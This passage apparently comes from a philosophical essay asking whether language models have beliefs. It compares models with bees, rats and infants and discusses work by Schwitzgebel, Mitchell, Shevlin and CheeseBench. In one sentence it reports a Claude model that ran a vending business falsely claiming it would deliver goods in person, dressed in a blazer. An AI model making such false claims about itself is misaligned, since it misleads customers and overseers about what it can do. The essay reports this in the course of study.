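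Schwitzgebel uses an asterisk for a similar purpose. On his usage, a language model has a belief* if it behaves in relevant ways like a believer, whatever else it lacks. He predicts that people will find such attributions useful and eventually drop the asterisk. If behaviour is enough for belief, language models may already have beliefs or may soon have them, and dropping the asterisk would be correct. If belief also requires consciousness, it is much harder to tell whether language models have beliefs.

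If people drop the asterisk, that will be good evidence that "believe" has a literal sense covering language models. But people can use a word literally and still be wrong. Prospectors who called pyrite "gold" meant the word literally, and it took tests of the mineral to correct them. Figdor herself compares psychological words with "gold", because chemists discovered what makes something gold long after people began using the word. Gold is defined by its atomic number, but researchers have not agreed on anything comparable for belief.

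The word "belief" could also change its meaning. In 2006 astronomers adopted a new definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, although Pluto itself had not changed. People might similarly come to use "belief" for what Schwitzgebel now calls belief*. "Language models have beliefs" would then be true in the new sense, but language models might still lack beliefs in the sense in which Searle said thermostats lack them.

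## What comparison with living things can show about AI

When people cannot agree on what belief is, they can start from a case they feel surer of and compare other cases with it. If a bee's behaviour is enough to show that it has beliefs, a machine that does as much should qualify too. This calibration argument uses judgments about living things to set a standard for machines:

1. A bee's performance in certain tests is good enough evidence that it has beliefs.
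2. A certain machine performs as well in those tests.
3. The same performance is equally good evidence in both.
4. So there is good enough evidence that the machine has beliefs.

Someone who is certain that the machine has no beliefs can reverse the argument and conclude that the bee's performance isn't enough for belief either. Both versions need the third premise, unless having beliefs is just behaving in certain ways. Carruthers, for example, thinks that bees' behavior is evidence about how their minds work, but a machine might behave the same way and work differently.

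### When equal performance is unequal evidence

Passing a test is evidence of belief only if a system with beliefs is more likely to pass than one without them. Suppose, for illustration, that a bee with beliefs would pass a certain test 80 per cent of the time and a bee without them 10 per cent. Passing then multiplies the odds that the bee has beliefs by eight. If a machine with beliefs would also pass 80 per cent of the time, but one without them could pass 40 per cent of the time by some other method, passing multiplies the odds for the machine by only two. If the probability of beliefs was 20 per cent for each before the test, passing raises it to about 67 per cent for the bee and 33 per cent for the machine.

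The third premise is therefore false if the machine has a way of passing the test that the bee lacks. The difference can also favour the machine, because an experimenter can rarely rule out that a bee remembers a useful route but can give a software agent a newly generated map.

Even two animals can reach the same score by different methods. In *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI researchers borrow controls from animal psychology. In one of their examples, chimpanzees trained to pick the picture that matched a sample were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose, rather than learning to match pictures. Pigeons in a similar task memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures but used a general rule when there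 were up to 768. The number of examples needed to rule out memorisation therefore depends on how much the subject can memorise, and a language model can memorise far more than a pigeon.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports a comparison between people and AI models in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 lecture. Her group used puzzles in which the solver sees how several coloured grids change and must change a new grid in the same way. When people produced the correct grid, they stated the rule the puzzle's designers intended about 90 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and two other models did so about 70 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples but missed the intended idea. Solvers may not have used the rule they stated, so this is only indirect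 evidence of their method. But it suggests that a correct grid was somewhat weaker evidence of understanding from these models than from a person.

### Known drives and separate actions

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, three researchers at Google DeepMind, encountered the third premise while studying how to tell whether an AI system is deceiving someone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps us infer the third. We usually have a fair idea of what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. If a hungry bee flies north, we can infer that it expects food there. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its beliefs and its goals, if it has any, so the same output fits many combinations of the two.

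Animals also act in ways that are separate from what they communicate. The best evidence that someone is lying is an action that contradicts what she says, as when she tells us a drawer is empty and then locks it. A model that only converses takes no such separate actions, so if it makes two contradictory statements, it is unclear why either should count as what it really believes. Smith and colleagues add that a model's beliefs change with context much more than an animal's do, so an experimenter who changes the situation may change the belief she was trying to measure.

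Experimenters can reduce these differences. A hungry rat may press a lever for food or out of habit, so psychologists devalue the food to find out which. With a model, experimenters can assign a goal and check whether the model pursues it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its abilities to achieve a given goal. Most models could estimate a block's height reasonably well from noisy measurements when that was their only task, but they did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. Measuring the ability separately matters because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, repeated failure may show that an agent lacks the ability rather than the goal.

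Software agents that edit files or run programs also take actions that can contradict their words, so Smith and colleagues suggest studying them. The contrast with animals therefore counts more against attributing beliefs to a chatbot than to a software agent.

### Training on descriptions of belief

Unlike bees, language models have learned how believers behave from huge amounts of text in which people describe what they and others believe, want and feel. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026) argues that this training already explains why models talk about their own mental states, so we don't need to suppose that what they say is true. Some of what models say about themselves is plainly false. When Anthropic let a Claude model run a vending machine business in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods to customers itself, dressed in a blazer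 and tie.

The problem is worst for a model's reports about itself. It also affects familiar psychological tests, such as false-belief tests, because the model's training data may include both the test and the usual answer. It matters less when the task is new and the model has to act on what it finds.

Psychologists solved a similar problem with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Mitchell describes how Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had learned to read people's expressions. The equivalent control for a language model is to ask it questions whose answers nobody has written down.

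Children also learn the word "believe" from other people, and nobody doubts their beliefs for that reason. Shevlin replies that children learn such concepts by interacting with the world and with other people, which is very different from how models have learned them. He accepts that this difference is a reason to distrust models' statements about themselves, but not strong evidence that they lack mental states.

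### Demands that no animal has to meet

We can also make the opposite mistake of judging a machine by a standard we would not apply to an animal. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) is about this kind of mistake.

A test that suits one kind of subject can hide an ability in another. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives an example involving dogs. Experimenters put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, so researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work suggested that the container had distracted them, and dogs did better in other tests. Language models have had similar trouble adding large numbers. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, which makes long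 numbers awkward to add. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better.

Another double standard is the claim that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Shevlin answers with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. We can explain our sense of temperature by its purpose (detecting when we are too hot or too cold), its method (comparing signals from warm and cold sensors), or the nerves that carry those signals. None of these explanations makes the others redundant. Similarly, a complete account of a model's calculations wouldn't by itself show that it had no beliefs. Elpidorou made the same argument about chemical explanations of bacteria.

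Perfect consistency is also too much to ask, since people lack it, as Smolin and Wilder note. We can reasonably ask whether a model contradicts itself more often than an animal we credit with beliefs, but few experiments allow that comparison.

So a fair comparison may need different tests for a bee and a machine, because each needs a test it can engage with and controls for the particular ways it could pass without the ability in question. Rane and colleagues recommend calling an ability "functional" until researchers have run these controls. Biologists already use this label. Adult meerkats, for example, bring injured prey to young pups and do so less as the pups grow. Biologists can call this functional teaching without claiming that the adults know what the pups have yet to learn. "Functional belief" would work much like Schwitzgebel's belief*, and we could apply it to both bees and models.

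### Shevlin's minimal cognitive agents

Shevlin proposes that language models may be minimal cognitive agents, which have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He bases this on a distinction between deep and shallow mental states. Whether someone is in a deep state, such as having mental imagery, depends on the mechanism that produces her behaviour. Some people who report having no mental images are still good at judging how an object would look if rotated. We say that they do this without imagery, not with a different kind of imagery. Belief is shallower, because we usually attribute it on the basis of stable patterns of behaviour. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against farming animals, we say that she believes eating meat is wrong without asking how her brain stores this.

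Shevlin suggests describing a belief by features such as how readily it responds to evidence, how widely it combines with other information, and how much emotion it carries. Human beliefs vary in these ways. For example, people with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often don't work out who did this or why. A language model can combine what a user has just told it with information on almost any subject, but it may lose what the user said when the conversation ends, and this causes it no distress. On Shevlin's proposal, the model's state can be a belief in a limited sense, even though it differs from a human belief.

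This may seem to count far too many systems as having beliefs, since people also predict chess computers by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's states concern only the game, while a language model's states cover most of what people can put into words, combine to produce new ideas, and can guide action outside the conversation. Any category that included both people and chess computers would be too broad to explain much.

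Shevlin's reply gives a good reason to treat models and chess computers differently, but it doesn't show that a model's states are about anything. He deliberately sets intentionality aside, which leaves his proposal open to its strongest objection. A state that responds weakly to evidence may still be a weak or unusual belief, but it must have content to be a belief at all. We can use the features he lists to judge how closely a state's role resembles that of a belief, but not whether the state has content, even if a system has a million such states rather than a hundred.

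Shevlin acknowledges that his argument is incomplete for anyone who accepts a demanding theory of content. He could add that psychologists study what jays remember without first settling such a theory, but they have reason to think that a jay's memory is about food, since the jay uses it to find food and natural selection favoured birds that did so. People dispute whether training gives a language model's states a comparable connection to the world. Shevlin's proposal is therefore more convincing as an account of what a language model's beliefs would be like if it had any.

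### Seven systems and five capacities

The table below compares the earlier results. "Constancy" is the perceptual constancy that Burge requires. "Goal-sensitive action" means changing behavior when the goal, or the value of an outcome, changes. "Flexible combination" means using separately acquired information together. "Not tested" means that none of the experiments described so far tested the capacity, though other researchers may have.

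| System | Learning | Constancy | Goal-sensitive action | Flexible combination | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Only through its dial | No | No |
| *E. coli* | Keeps a record for a few seconds | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| *Stentor* | Habituates; association uncertain | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Honeybee | Yes | Not tested | Probably; it seeks what the hive lacks | Yes, in navigation | No |
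| Rat | Yes | Not tested | Yes, unless acting from habit | Yes | No |
| Infant | Yes | Not tested, but seems to track hidden objects | Not found before about age two | Not tested | Not yet |
| Language model | Yes, but unevenly | Depends on what counts | Partly | Yes, with lapses | Fluent, but whether it means anything is disputed |

How systems compare in a column depends heavily on how the column is defined. Turning a thermostat's dial changes what the thermostat does, so it meets a loose standard for goal-sensitive action that infants seem to fail. It fails Dickinson's stricter standard because it doesn't represent the effects of its actions.

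The constancy column raises a different problem for language models, because a model that receives only text has no shadows or viewing angles to correct for. We could count giving the same answer to different wordings of a question as constancy, but it is unclear whether this is the same capacity as perceptual constancy or only resembles it.

Even when a simple test can be adapted well for AI models, they don't always do well on it. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) turned nine standard experiments on rats and mice into small maps made of text characters. The models weren't told the goal of any task and had to discover it from rewards and penalties. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 86.7 per cent of trials on average, compared with an estimated 78.9 per cent for rodents. It also solved every trial of a maze that required remembering which arms it had already visited, where the estimate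 for rodents was 70 per cent.

The results were very different in the shuttle box, where an animal learns to move to the other side when a signal warns of a shock. Rats manage this about 70 per cent of the time. Most of the leading models succeeded in 10 to 40 per cent of trials, while a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reached 95 per cent. A simple learning program that recorded how well each action had worked in each situation scored 100 per cent, although it failed every trial in the spatial mazes. Bugaud suggests that the leading models were too cautious early on. If so, their low scores reflect how they tend to act rather than a lack of ability.

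These figures are rough. The leading models had only ten attempts at each task in each of three display formats, and their scores use the best format for each task. The rodent figures are estimates from published experiments with different procedures. One model's score varied between 20 and 57 per cent when only the interface changed, so Bugaud describes the results as measuring a model together with its interface. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) similarly warns that instructions, tools and memory can alter a model's apparent psychological profile. It is therefore harder to identify what is being tested with a model than with a rat.

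We expect anything with a harder ability to have the easier ones too, because animals usually do. An animal that can plan a route can also see obstacles and learn from a shock, since its ancestors needed those abilities first. Training on text doesn't require this order, so a model can learn to discuss a medical diagnosis before it has had to learn to avoid a penalty. *CogGym* (2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 published experiments and also found uneven progress. Newer and larger models reproduced people's everyday judgments better than older ones, but improvement was considerably slower than in mathematics and coding.

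This is a problem for any single ranking of minds in which a system at a high level must already have passed the lower ones. The language model ranks highest in the table for language and for the range of information it can combine, but there is clearer evidence that a rat acts for a goal. Intentionality could still come in degrees along several dimensions, as in one of the graded views. But we cannot infer from a model's success at a hard test that it would pass the simple ones, or dismiss that success because it fails a simple one.
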